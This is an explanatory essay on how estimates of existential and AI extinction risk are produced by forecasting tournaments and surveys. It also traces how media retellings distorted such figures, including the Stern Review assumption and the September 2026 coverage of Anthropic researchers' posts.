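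The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* also reports forecasts for all causes combined. The median expert gave a 20 percent chance of catastrophe and a 6 percent chance of extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 9 percent and 1 percent. Somebody could accurately quote the experts' 20 percent for catastrophe from any cause to alarm people, or the superforecasters' 0.38 percent for extinction from AI to reassure them, even though the first number is more than 50 times the second.

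Some outcomes that might count as existential fall outside both end states. If an AI took permanent control of the world without killing many people, for example, that would not count as a catastrophe under the tournament's definitions.

After the tournament, the organizers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can cheaply replace human labor or change the world as much as that would, would exist by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225 to 1 percent, and the AI experts raised theirs from 2 to 6 percent. The comparison is approximate because the follow-up question didn't repeat the definition of extinction. Still, it suggests that the superforecasters doubted AGI would kill everyone, and that their low estimates didn't come mainly from doubting it would arrive.

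### How much weight the tournament deserves

The participants were not a random sample of informed people. About 42 percent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which looks for the most effective ways to do good and pays close attention to existential risk. Only 9 percent of the superforecasters had. About half the experts also dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Among the superforecasters, Peter McCluskey, who was more worried about AI than most, noticed nobody in his part of the tournament with substantial machine learning expertise. In an account that Astral Codex Ten quotes, he wrote that many superforecasters suspected recent progress in AI was hype.

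Because nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction, the organizers rewarded people on questions about the distant future for predicting what other participants would say. The people who did this best also gave lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of superforecasters on this measure gave a median of 0.088 percent for extinction from AI by 2100. Predicting others' answers well may be a sign of good judgment in general, but superforecasters are a fairly small community, and Hadshar notes that they did better mainly at predicting one another.

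Waiting until 2100 won't show which estimate is right either. Humanity has a 97 percent chance of avoiding extinction from AI by then if the true risk is 3 percent, and a 99.6 percent chance if it is 0.4 percent, so survival would barely favor the lower estimate.

Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33 percent. After reading the results, he lowered it to between 20 and 25 percent, and joked that the part of his brain that produces such numbers would go on strike if he lowered it further. This unusually frank description of a degree of belief shows that an informed person remained very worried, but it gives no reason to think 20 percent is a better estimate than 5 percent.

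### Forecasts made since 2022

By 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI. Across four tests of AI ability, superforecasters had given the results that occurred an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts had given them 24.6 percent. One of these results was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent.

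The experts, who gave higher estimates of the danger, also did better on the AI questions. But across all subjects the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and people's accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk. The errors about AI are a good reason to expect powerful systems sooner, but weaker evidence about whether such systems would kill everyone. Even when they assumed AGI, the superforecasters had put the chance of that happening by 2100 at only 1 percent.

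The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a different and larger panel, which includes computer scientists, economists and policy specialists. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey from May and June 2026 that asked again about the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within a five-year period. If AI progress is slow up to 2030, the median expert sees a 2 percent chance that AI will cause such a catastrophe by 2100. If progress is rapid, the median expert puts that chance at 10 percent, and the chance of such a catastrophe from any cause at 15 percent.

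Comparing this estimate with the 12 percent that AI experts gave in 2022 doesn't show that experts' worries have eased, because the earlier number was unconditional and came from 30 AI specialists, while the newer one assumes rapid progress and comes from a broader group. In the same survey, experts gave a 62 percent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would kill about 16 million times as many people as that 50-death minimum.

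Combining the estimates for slow and rapid progress into one overall figure requires weighting each by the probability of its scenario. The institute had asked what share of panelists would say in 2030 that the world most resembled the rapid scenario, but the panel's first report, in 2025, seemed to present the answer, 23 percent, as the probability of rapid progress by 2030. A critic compared this to an election, where a forecast that a candidate will get 55 percent of the vote doesn't mean that the candidate has a 55 percent chance of winning. The institute corrected its report and its summary, *Introducing LEAP*.

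More discussion doesn't necessarily lead forecasters to agree. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes another project, in which skeptics and worried forecasters each spent between 25 and 100 hours on their disagreement. They could summarize each other's arguments well, but at the end the skeptics' median estimate of the danger was still 0.12 percent and the worried group's was still 20 percent. The median of a mixed group would depend mostly on how many of each the organizers had invited.

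### What 2,778 AI researchers said

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the best-known survey of AI researchers, has a much larger sample. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues collected answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading venues. The survey had four questions about extremely bad outcomes. Each person got the first question below and one of the other three.

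| Question, slightly shortened | Share who gave at least 10% | Median |
|---|---|---|
| If AI comes to do every task better and more cheaply than people, how likely is an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction? | 38% | 5% |
| How likely are AI advances to cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment? | 47% | 5% |
| How likely are they to do so within the next 100 years? | 41% | 5% |
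| How likely is human inability to control advanced AI to cause extinction or similar disempowerment? | 51% | 10% |

People often sum this up, correctly, by saying that between 38 and 51 percent of the researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance to extinction or something equally bad. Those percentages are shares of researchers, not probabilities of extinction, and a researcher who gives at least a 10 percent chance doesn't necessarily expect extinction. The mean estimate can also be below 10 percent. If five researchers answer 10 percent and another five answer 1 percent, half of them have given at least 10 percent, but the mean is 5.5 percent.

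The median and the mean can also differ greatly. For the second question, the median was 5 percent, but the mean was 16.2 percent because some people gave very high answers. A writer could call either number "AI researchers' estimate". Both numbers cover extinction or permanent disempowerment, but headlines in January 2024 announced a 5 percent chance that AI could wipe out humanity, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

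The last question received higher answers than the second, which is inconsistent because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction or disempowerment. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves, but mentioning a cause may have made the outcome more believable, as mentioning an earthquake did for the flood in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment.

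In 2023, 68 percent of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance. Grace and colleagues warn that AI researchers are experts in AI rather than forecasting, and that readers shouldn't treat the researchers' predictions as a reliable guide. The survey is good evidence that serious worry is common in the field, but much weaker evidence that 5 percent is the right probability.

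### Surveys that measure agreement or lesser harms

Some surveys that people cite in arguments about the probability of doom don't measure it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) asked 111 AI experts how far they agreed with various statements. About 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that people generally overstate those risks. If everyone answered both questions, at least 20 percent must have agreed with both. Someone could reasonably hold both views if they think the danger is real but smaller than people generally claim.

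Field emailed 1,090 people and about a tenth responded, so those with strong opinions may have been more likely to take part. Agreement that people overstate catastrophic risks also varied by occupation, averaging 1.57 among safety researchers, 3.27 among academics and 3.57 among people in industry on a five-point scale where 5 meant strong agreement. A sample with more safety researchers would have shown less agreement.

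Another study does use probabilities, but for a much lower threshold of harm. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts judged that 18 of 24 areas of AI risk had at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. According to the study's announcement, *New paper*, such outcomes could include more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or other harms. Those figures are a tenth of Bostrom and Cirkovic's global catastrophe benchmark for deaths and a hundredth of their benchmark for economic losses, so the finding does not directly estimate the chance of extinction.

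### How the answer format changes the answer

The format in which people answer can affect their estimates more than what they know. In a survey connected with the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public to estimate the chance of extinction, some in odds such as "1 in 1,000" and others in percentages. Those who answered in odds gave estimates about six orders of magnitude lower, a difference that would turn 5 percent into 1 in 20 million.

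The two formats also came with different examples of probabilities, so the experiment doesn't show whether the odds format or the examples caused the difference. Reading about the chance of dying from lightning may lead people to start from a very small number, or answering in percentages may lead them to think only of numbers between 1 and 99. Either way, many people evidently had no settled belief before they were asked.

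Critics asked whether the experts' estimates might also depend on the format. An employee of the institute, speaking in a personal capacity, replied that most experts already held considered views and that superforecasters are used to reasoning about probabilities. The effect is probably smaller for them. But an effect a thousand times smaller would still be a factor of 1,000, and the tournament didn't test for a format effect. Its participants also received background material listing seven earlier forecasts about AI, four of which were exactly 5 percent.

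Preset answers can limit what people express in a survey. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) adapted the second question from Grace and colleagues' survey for the audience at a Harvard talk by Soares, who argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. People chose from seven ranges, the lowest being "under 5%". Kestin and Soares counted that answer as 2.5%, so someone who believed the risk was 1 in a million had the same effect on the average as someone who believed it was 1 in 40.

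The median answer was 50 percent before the talk and 70 percent afterwards, compared with 5 percent among the researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about the end of humanity, and they had to assume in their answers that AI companies would go largely unimpeded. Kestin and Soares acknowledge both differences. The 20-point rise overstates the change, because the median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. Of the 89 people who answered both times, 61 percent chose the same range, and the mean rose by about 6 points.

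Wording also affects forecasts of dates. Grace and colleagues asked some people when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and asked others the same question about every job. The two events are nearly the same, but the first group forecast a 50 percent chance by 2047 and the second by 2116.

A simple check is to convert a percentage into a "1 in N" chance, or the reverse, and ask whether the estimate still seems right. Someone who says "0.1 percent" to mean "almost impossible" may hesitate to say "1 in 1,000", because a 1 in 1,000 chance of human extinction sounds alarming.

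### Ord's estimates and the charge of exaggeration

Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* are among the most widely quoted personal estimates. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the coming century at 1 in 6, including 1 in 10 from AI and 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics. He said the numbers were rough and that the true risks could easily be three times higher or lower.

| Cause | Ord: existential catastrophe by 2120 | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 |
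|---|---|---|
| All causes | 1 in 6 | 1 in 100 |
| AI | 1 in 10 | About 1 in 260 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 1,350 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 56,000 |

Astral Codex Ten compared the estimates in the first row directly and described Ord's as a 16 percent chance of extinction by 2100. But Ord's estimate also covers unrecoverable collapse and permanent dystopia, and his period is 20 years longer. His numbers should therefore be higher than the superforecasters' even if he agreed with them about everything.

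Ord's broader end state can't explain the whole pattern, though. Ord and the superforecasters nearly agree about nuclear war but differ more than 300-fold about engineered pandemics. A nuclear war could also cause an unrecoverable collapse, so counting such collapses should have raised Ord's figure for nuclear war too. Most of the gap on pandemics probably reflects a real disagreement about what engineered diseases could do.

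The philosopher David Thorstad thinks many such estimates are far too high. In his blog series *Exaggerating the Risks*, he argues that leading figures in effective altruism have overstated some risks by orders of magnitude, sometimes on very little evidence. He began with climate change, which Ord had given a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and compared Ord's discussion with a more detailed report by John Halstead. Thorstad also describes a "regression to the inscrutable", in which defenders of a high estimate move from dangers that others can check, such as extreme heat, to indirect ones that nobody can.

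One reader objected that Ord had adjusted a general estimate of how likely extinction is, without trying to model climate scenarios in detail, so it was unfair to judge his number by the standards of a long technical report. But if that is how Ord arrived at it, Thorstad's point about thin evidence still holds. Another reader complained that Thorstad compared two authors from the same movement and left out mainstream climate researchers, who tend to see the danger as greater.

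Thin evidence also doesn't prove that an estimate is too high. A person who knows little about a danger may choose about 5 percent because it sounds modest, when the true figure could be far lower or somewhat higher. Thorstad therefore needs a separate argument for each hazard. This is easiest for climate change, where scientists can examine particular routes to extinction, and harder for AI, where they have less to examine. He did review Carlsmith's report on AI and gave its conclusion a much lower probability than Carlsmith had.

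Thorstad thinks the subject deserves attention even if the estimate is lower. He has written that even a 1 percent chance of literal extinction this century should be frightening enough to change people's lives. Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 would still be about 1 percent if it were divided by 16.

### When a reassuring calculation may be wrong

Very low probabilities need a different kind of check. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a scientific report that puts the chance of some disaster at one in a billion. That number assumes the report's argument is sound. If *X* is the disaster and *A* means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

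*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* given *A*) × *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* given not *A*) × *P*(not *A*)

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it does. The second half of the formula is then one in a million, which makes the overall probability about 1,000 times what the report stated. Nearly all of that risk comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

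A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the best journals. Mistakes can occur in the theory, the model or the arithmetic. Before an American nuclear test in 1954, the bomb's designers predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons, but it reached 15 because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium.

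Ord and colleagues' main example is the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth by creating a black hole or a hypothetical substance called strange matter. Physicists calculated that the chance of an American collider causing a disaster through strange matter was less than 2 in a billion per year. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent, more than a million times the risk they had calculated.

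The argument did contain a flaw. It relied partly on the Earth having survived natural particle collisions, but nobody would be around to notice if it hadn't. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected this five years after the collider started running. Their own estimate was even lower, less than one in a trillion per year. So experts can miss a serious flaw in a safety argument, though its conclusion may still be correct.

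Ord and colleagues then considered the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, which was about to start operating. The Earth had about 6.5 billion people, so a probability *p* of destroying it was equivalent to at least 6.5 billion × *p* expected deaths. As an illustration, they supposed that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths in return for the research:

1. The probability of disaster would have to be below 1,000 ÷ 6.5 billion, or about 1.5 in 10 million.
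2. Suppose the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed.
3. The chance of disaster if it was flawed would then have to be below 0.15 percent.

They thought it too bold to assume such a low figure without further argument, and concluded that the existing safety report shouldn't be the final assessment.

The result depends heavily on the last of these numbers, which is also the hardest to estimate. A mistake in a proof that something is safe doesn't make that thing dangerous. If the chance of disaster given a flaw were one in a million, the collider would pass the test easily. For a black hole to destroy the Earth, the collider would have to create one that survived instead of evaporating and then grew quickly. Someone who finds that combination very unlikely on other grounds can reasonably use a much lower number than 0.15 percent.

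Independent arguments also help. The physicists who studied black holes at the new collider offered three. First, black holes would evaporate. Second, if they didn't evaporate, they would also be unable to shed their electric charge, which they would have to do to be dangerous. Third, if they could shed their charge without evaporating, any that grew fast enough to matter would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. Three independent arguments, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, would all be flawed only once in a billion cases, though arguments that share some of the same physics aren't fully independent.

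Some people worried that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, so the two possibilities cancel out. They also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there is a 90 percent chance that their method is wrong and the report's one in a billion is right, the overall estimate is about one in 10 million, or 100 times the report's figure.

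The same correction lowers very high estimates. Suppose the chance of doom is 99.9 percent if an argument is sound. If the argument has a 5 percent chance of being flawed, and the chance of doom is 10 percent if it is flawed, the overall estimate falls to about 95 percent. The chance of survival rises from 0.1 percent to about 4.6 percent, an increase of about 46 times.

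## Finding where a claim was exaggerated in retelling

A doom claim may pass through several people before it reaches a reader, and any of them can change it unintentionally. To check for changes, a reader can find the earliest version and compare it with the one they saw, looking at the end state, the period, the causes, the probability and who gave that probability. In 2016, journalists and researchers turned an assumption in an economic model into an estimate of the chance of human extinction. In September 2026, one researcher's personal estimate about AI became news around the world within a day, and the headlines changed it in several ways.

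### How an assumption became an estimate

The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, had to decide how much weight to give to harm that future generations would suffer. Economists usually count harm for less the further away it is. Stern rejected impatience as a reason for doing so, but accepted that a meteorite or a nuclear war might mean there was nobody left to harm. The review therefore assumed a 0.1 percent chance each year that humanity would come to an end. On that assumption, harm a hundred years away counts about 90 percent as much as the same harm today. The assumption also implies a chance of extinction within a century:

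1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰ = 9.5%

The number reached the public through *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016*, a report by Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues (2016) on disasters that would kill at least a tenth of humanity. *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events*, by the risk communication consultant Sandman (2016), traces how the claim changed within the report. The report's main text said that the Stern Review had "suggested" a 0.1 percent yearly chance of extinction, which Sandman considers technically accurate but misleading. A full-page pull-quote repeated that sentence, then called the number an "estimate" and added that, if it was correct, a typical person was over five times more likely to die in an extinction event than in a car crash.

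Robinson Meyer's Atlantic story *Human Extinction Isn't That Unlikely* (2016) was built around that comparison, and its subtitle stated it without the "if". Meyer gave the chance of dying in a car crash as 1 in 9,395 per year, or 1 in 120 (0.83 percent) over a lifetime. Stern's assumption of a 0.1 percent chance of extinction per year gives 7.7 percent over an 80-year life, about nine times as much. The arithmetic was sound, and "more than five times" was cautious, but nobody had any evidence for the 0.1 percent.

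Later versions included Geier (2016), in *Don’t Worry About Car Crashes, You’re Just Going to Die*, a Fortune article, as well as Slashdot's *Global Catastrophe, Even Human Extinction, Isn't All That Unlikely* and BioEdge's *The end is nigh!*

| Version | What the 0.1 percent was | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Stern Review | An assumption in an economic model | |
| Text of the 2016 report | A chance that Stern "suggested" | The purpose of the number disappeared |
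| Pull-quote in the same report | An "estimate" that might be correct | The assumption became an estimate |
| The Atlantic | The basis of a fact about typical people | The "if" disappeared |
| Geier | A chance that the Stern Review "believe" in | The estimate became a belief |
| Slashdot | The Global Challenges Foundation's estimate for climate change or accidental nuclear war | The source and the causes changed |
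| BioEdge | A risk that "scientists" had suggested | One review's assumption became the view of a profession |

Each change was small, and a reader who compared each version only with the previous one might have accepted it. But by the end, Geier was joking that "we're all doomed anyway", and BioEdge was telling readers that human extinction was "reasonably likely". Geier also converted 1 in 120 to 1.2 percent, which made car crashes look almost 50 percent deadlier than they are.

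Sandman gives another example of the same mistake. In 2004 an economist at the American Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ran a set of assumptions about a flu pandemic through a computer program and got a figure of 2 to 7.4 million deaths. The media widely reported this as the number of deaths the agency "predicted" from bird flu. In both cases, a reader who checked the original source would have found the word "assume" or a similar word near the number.

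### A tenth of humanity or all of it

The Atlantic story also combined two different outcomes. Stern's assumption was about human extinction, while the 2016 report was mostly about disasters that kill at least 10 percent of people. Meyer noticed the difference and reasoned that the extinction figure probably understated the risk of dying in a global disaster.

He was right that a disaster killing at least a tenth of humanity must be at least as likely as extinction, but most people would survive a disaster that killed only a tenth. If the 0.1 percent had been the yearly chance of a disaster that killed exactly a tenth of humanity at random, a typical person's chance of dying in one over an 80-year life would be about 0.80 percent, slightly less than the chance of dying in a car crash. The comparison that made the story famous holds only if the number refers to extinction or something close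 to it.

Sandman repeats the confusion while explaining the error, using "mass extinction event" for any disaster that kills a tenth of humanity. He adds that two pandemics have met that standard, so by his usage humanity has already survived two mass extinction events.

A critic on Tumblr pointed out what had happened to Stern's number. The Global Priorities Project, the Oxford group behind the report, then accepted the criticism in a published list of errata and linked to it. At the group's request, the Atlantic changed its text and admitted in a note that it had presented "an economic modeling assumption" as "a vetted scholarly estimate". But the note gave the assumption as a ".01 chance" per year, which is ten times too high. At that rate, humanity would have a 63 percent chance of dying out within a century.

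### Two posts in September 2026

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on X on September 8, 2026. He wrote that those who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is over. He was describing what other people believed, and he wrote "could" without giving a probability.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, reproduces his post, in which he wrote, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Hubinger added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Western Standard's *Anthropic AI researcher warns 'AI could kill all humans' within 'next decade'* reports that he later said he thought the risk from current models was minimal and that he was worried about "superintelligence arising from recursive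 self-improvement". Recursive self-improvement means AI systems helping to build more capable ones, which then do the same.

CBS News reported Hubinger's estimate under the headline *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. The San Francisco site SFist used *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026). Tom's Hardware's headline was *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, and The News International's was *Anthropic researchers warn 'AI could kill all humans'* (2026).

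| Wording | Chance | End state | Period | Whose view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger's post | Over 10% | All humans killed | Next decade | His own, "personally" |
| Tom's Hardware headline | Over 10% | All humans killed | Next 10 years | One researcher |
| CBS News headline | Over 10% | All humans killed | None | One researcher |
| Maxwell's headline | 10% | All humans killed | Within 10 years | One researcher |
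| Western Standard headline | None | All humans killed | Next decade | One researcher |
| The News International headline | None | All humans killed | None | "Researchers" |

All five headlines accurately reported the end state, the part that people most often exaggerate. Hubinger had written about the death of everyone. But two headlines left out the probability, two left out the time period, and one turned a single researcher into several. None included the word "personally" or mentioned that he was worried about future systems.

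Three of the headlines also combined "could", from Hubinger's first sentence, with the probability in his second or with the time period. Read literally, a "10% chance AI could kill all humans" is the chance that AI becomes *able* to kill everyone, which would be less alarming than the chance that it does. Most readers probably took it to mean the chance that AI does kill everyone, as Hubinger seems to have meant. Western Standard's article garbled the sentence further by giving a more than 10 percent chance that researchers "really do earnestly believe" in the danger.

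Some articles were more careful than their headlines. Maxwell's reported that Hubinger thought current risks were low, but its summary said the 10 percent applied "without proper safeguards", a condition that wasn't in his post. Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* explained that the number was Hubinger's own and that Anthropic had not officially adopted it. But it also presented a smoother wording of his estimate as a direct quotation, though he hadn't written it, so quotations are worth checking even in careful articles.

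### How "could by 2030" became "will"

Retellings changed Coxon's post more than they changed Hubinger's. RadarOnline's headline, *AI Could 'Kill Us All' by 2030, Whistleblower Warns in Chilling Message* (2026), omitted that Coxon was reporting what people at AI companies believed and presented the claim as his own warning. A headline in Metro Vaartha, a Malayalam-language Indian news site, translates as "AI will kill us all within 10 years", which changes "could" to "will" and moves the date from the end of the decade to 2036.

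The Daily Beast's *AI Insiders Issue Terrifying Warning to All Humanity* moved the date earlier. It opened with three Anthropic researchers, Coxon, Hubinger and Samuel Marks, warning that AI could wipe out humanity by 2030. Marks had written that some developers feared extinction within "the next few years", but Hubinger's estimate ran to 2036. If his 10 percent probability were spread evenly over the ten years, about 4 percent would fall before the end of 2030, and probably less, since he thought the danger would come from systems that didn't exist yet. The article did give his actual period further down.

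Coxon said on television that today's AI was not an imminent threat. The headline of CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough"* (2026) omits this qualification, although "could grow" at least places the danger in the future. The celebrity news site TMZ covered his CNN interview with Anderson Cooper in *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Explains Why He Exposed A.I. Fears* (2026), telling readers that they didn't have to worry about AI wiping out the world "yet". Two days later, in *A.I. Researcher Jacob Coxon Reveals When Robots Could Wipe Out the Human* (2026), TMZ promised to tell them how much time they had left. "Reveals" suggests that Coxon knew a date and had kept it secret, but he was guessing like everybody else. The headline also mentions only robots, though Coxon hadn't limited the danger to them.

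In a later interview, Cooper asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for his own probability. Amodei replied that a fixed percentage makes the outcome sound like "a roll of the dice". He thought the chance of something going wrong was very low if people took the right path, and could be even higher than the estimates under discussion if they took the wrong one, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI*. This doesn't necessarily contradict Hubinger. If the right path carried a 1 percent risk and the wrong path 20 percent, and the two were equally likely, the overall risk would be 10.5 percent. But a reader who hears only "10 percent" can't tell that most of the risk might depend on which path people take.

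### What the critics refuted

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus answered the coverage within two days. He thought Coxon was a useful witness to what people at OpenAI and Anthropic believed, but complained that the media rarely separated such testimony from matters outside Coxon's expertise. RadarOnline's headline had dropped that distinction. Marcus also objected that he had never seen anyone explain convincingly how a superintelligence would kill every last person. His objection is part of the wider dispute about whether a doom claim needs a specific scenario.

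But Marcus's own headline, "AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030", contradicts a prediction that neither researcher had made. Coxon had written "could", and Hubinger's estimate left almost a 90 percent chance of survival until 2036, so someone who agreed with Hubinger completely could still expect humanity to be alive in 2030. To refute Hubinger, Marcus needed to argue that the chance of extinction was well below 10 percent, as he does in parts of his article.

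A similar change appears in Marx's *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, which begins by telling readers they have probably heard that "we might just have 10 years left". A chance of just over 10 percent within ten years has become a possible ten-year limit on everyone's life, which is easier to dismiss than the original claim.

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in Prospect, the science writer Philip Ball complains that journalists assumed the people making AI must know best and barely asked where their claims came from. He describes Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, calling Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable" on the BBC's *Newsnight*. The presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, could only answer "Wow. Oh my god."

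Software engineer Jake Gold argues in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026) that people who hear "10%" from the head of alignment science at an AI company assume it is an expert estimate. But nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a record of predicting one. Tom's Hardware joked that Hubinger's figure was just below the New York Jets' chance of reaching the playoffs. Forecasters can check their football odds against thousands of past games, but Hubinger had nothing comparable.

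Gold and Ball are right that building AI doesn't make somebody an authority on human extinction, though it does give them some relevant knowledge, such as how quickly the systems are improving and how well the safety methods work. Gold's remedy is to stop giving numbers, but readers would then have to guess how likely the speaker thinks extinction is, since "AI could kill everyone" is compatible with a chance of 1 in a million or 9 in 10. It would be better to keep the number and label it as a personal judgment.

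### When the number survives but its meaning changes

A writer can copy a number accurately and still mislead by attaching it to a different outcome. In the New York Times article that contained the sentence about a gallon of anthrax, Broad and Metz ask how scientists assess the risk of a pandemic that "would wipe out most human life". They answer that scientists consider it "low, if not zero", and support this with Ord's estimate of a 1 in 30 chance of an existential catastrophe from a pandemic within a century.

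The question and the answer concern different events, since humanity might recover from a pandemic that killed most people. Nearly all pandemics that could cause an existential catastrophe would kill most people, so anyone who accepts Ord's figure should think the event in the question is *more* likely than 1 in 30. Ord's figure also covers only engineered pandemics. And a 1 in 30 chance of humanity losing its future is hard to describe as "low, if not zero".

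An Australian minister also quoted Ord's number correctly but made his estimate seem more frightening than it is, whereas Broad and Metz's passage makes it seem more reassuring. In a text published by the Australian Treasury (2026), the minister defines extinction as "No survivors, no recovery, no second act" and then says that Ord puts the odds of such a catastrophe at 1 in 6. But Ord's estimate is for existential risk, which also includes catastrophes with survivors, so his chance of extinction alone is presumably lower.

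### Why retelling distorts in both directions

Sandman has a theory of why people find these risks hard to pass on accurately. A risk such as human extinction is both awful and, by most estimates, unlikely. Its awfulness seems to call for precautions, but its low probability seems to be a reason not to worry. People resolve this tension by focusing on one of the two facts. Some focus on the size of the disaster and ignore its low probability or argue, as in the Atlantic headline, that it isn't so unlikely. Others focus on the low probability and shrug the disaster off or insist that it wouldn't be so bad.

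Which one people choose depends largely on what Sandman calls outrage, which is how upsetting a risk is, regardless of how much harm it is likely to do. People feel more outrage about dangers that are unfamiliar, memorable, dreaded, or under someone else's control. He illustrates this with two hazards. One kills 50 people a year, scattered across the country. The other has a 1 in 10 chance of wiping out a neighborhood of 5,000 people in the next decade. Each causes an average of 50 deaths a year, but people will probably accept the first and certainly not the second.

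AI scores high on most of these measures. James Hammitt of the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis told Broad and Metz that people tolerate familiar risks and fear new ones, and that they neither understand AI nor feel in control of it. A headline writer who wants readers to care will naturally keep "kill all humans" and cut the word "personally".

Outrage doesn't always make a danger seem bigger. Sandman thinks people who can't bear their fear may deny the danger, as many did with nuclear war. People may also stop thinking about a danger if they believe they can't do anything about it, and they tend to treat an extremely small chance as zero. They may also dislike the proposed precautions more than the danger, as when some Americans in the Cold War preferred the risk of nuclear war to the risk of Soviet domination.

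He also describes a "seesaw" in people who are torn about a risk. If they hear how terrible a disaster would be, they reply that it is too unlikely to bother with, but if they hear that it is unlikely, they reply that it is too terrible to live with. An exaggerated headline may therefore make some readers more likely to dismiss the danger.

President Donald Trump called the AI warnings a "Hoax" and compared them to claims that "We’ll all be dead in 12 years" because of global warming, as quoted in RadarOnline's *'This Is More Sobering Than I Imagined'* (2026). The 12-year figure probably comes from a 2018 United Nations report on how far emissions would have to fall by 2030 to limit warming to 1.5 °C. That report didn't predict that everyone would die. Other people exaggerated it, and Trump then used the exaggeration to dismiss warnings about both climate change and AI.

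Sandman bases his account mostly on four decades of consulting, and he points out that clients pay him to raise or lower outrage. His account explains the pattern of the September coverage well, but so do simpler causes, such as short headlines and hurried writers.

### Whether doom talk is marketing

Several critics think AI companies benefit from frightening people, since a product that could end the world must be powerful. In a title, Marx accuses "Big AI" of wanting to fill its pockets. The AZB's *Anthropic Safety Researcher Warns AI Could Pose Existential Risk* reports that the computer scientist Wendy Hall suggested to the BBC that some warnings might reflect marketing pressures as companies prepared for possible stock market debuts. Ball calls the whole idea a story the industry has imposed on everyone else.

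This may mean that the people giving the warnings don't believe them, or that the warnings make the companies richer whether or not anyone believes them. There is a good deal of evidence against the first explanation. Coxon resigned two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, according to RadarOnline, and publicly called for measures that might include a temporary ban on making models more capable. He kept his OpenAI shares, but a ban would hardly raise their price. Hinton left Google to talk more freely about the dangers. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a letter in July asking the American government to help develop ways of deliberately pacing AI development, according to CBS News.

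The belief is also older than the products. Ball himself cites warnings by Bostrom in 2014 and by the physicist Stephen Hawking, neither of whom was selling AI, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that the industry imposed the story. Zack Korman, a security entrepreneur who was at Oxford when the effective altruism movement took up the subject, told Broad and Metz that too many thinkers interpret all events in light of a story they have told for more than a decade. If he is right, these people are sincere, but that is poor evidence that current systems confirm their fears.

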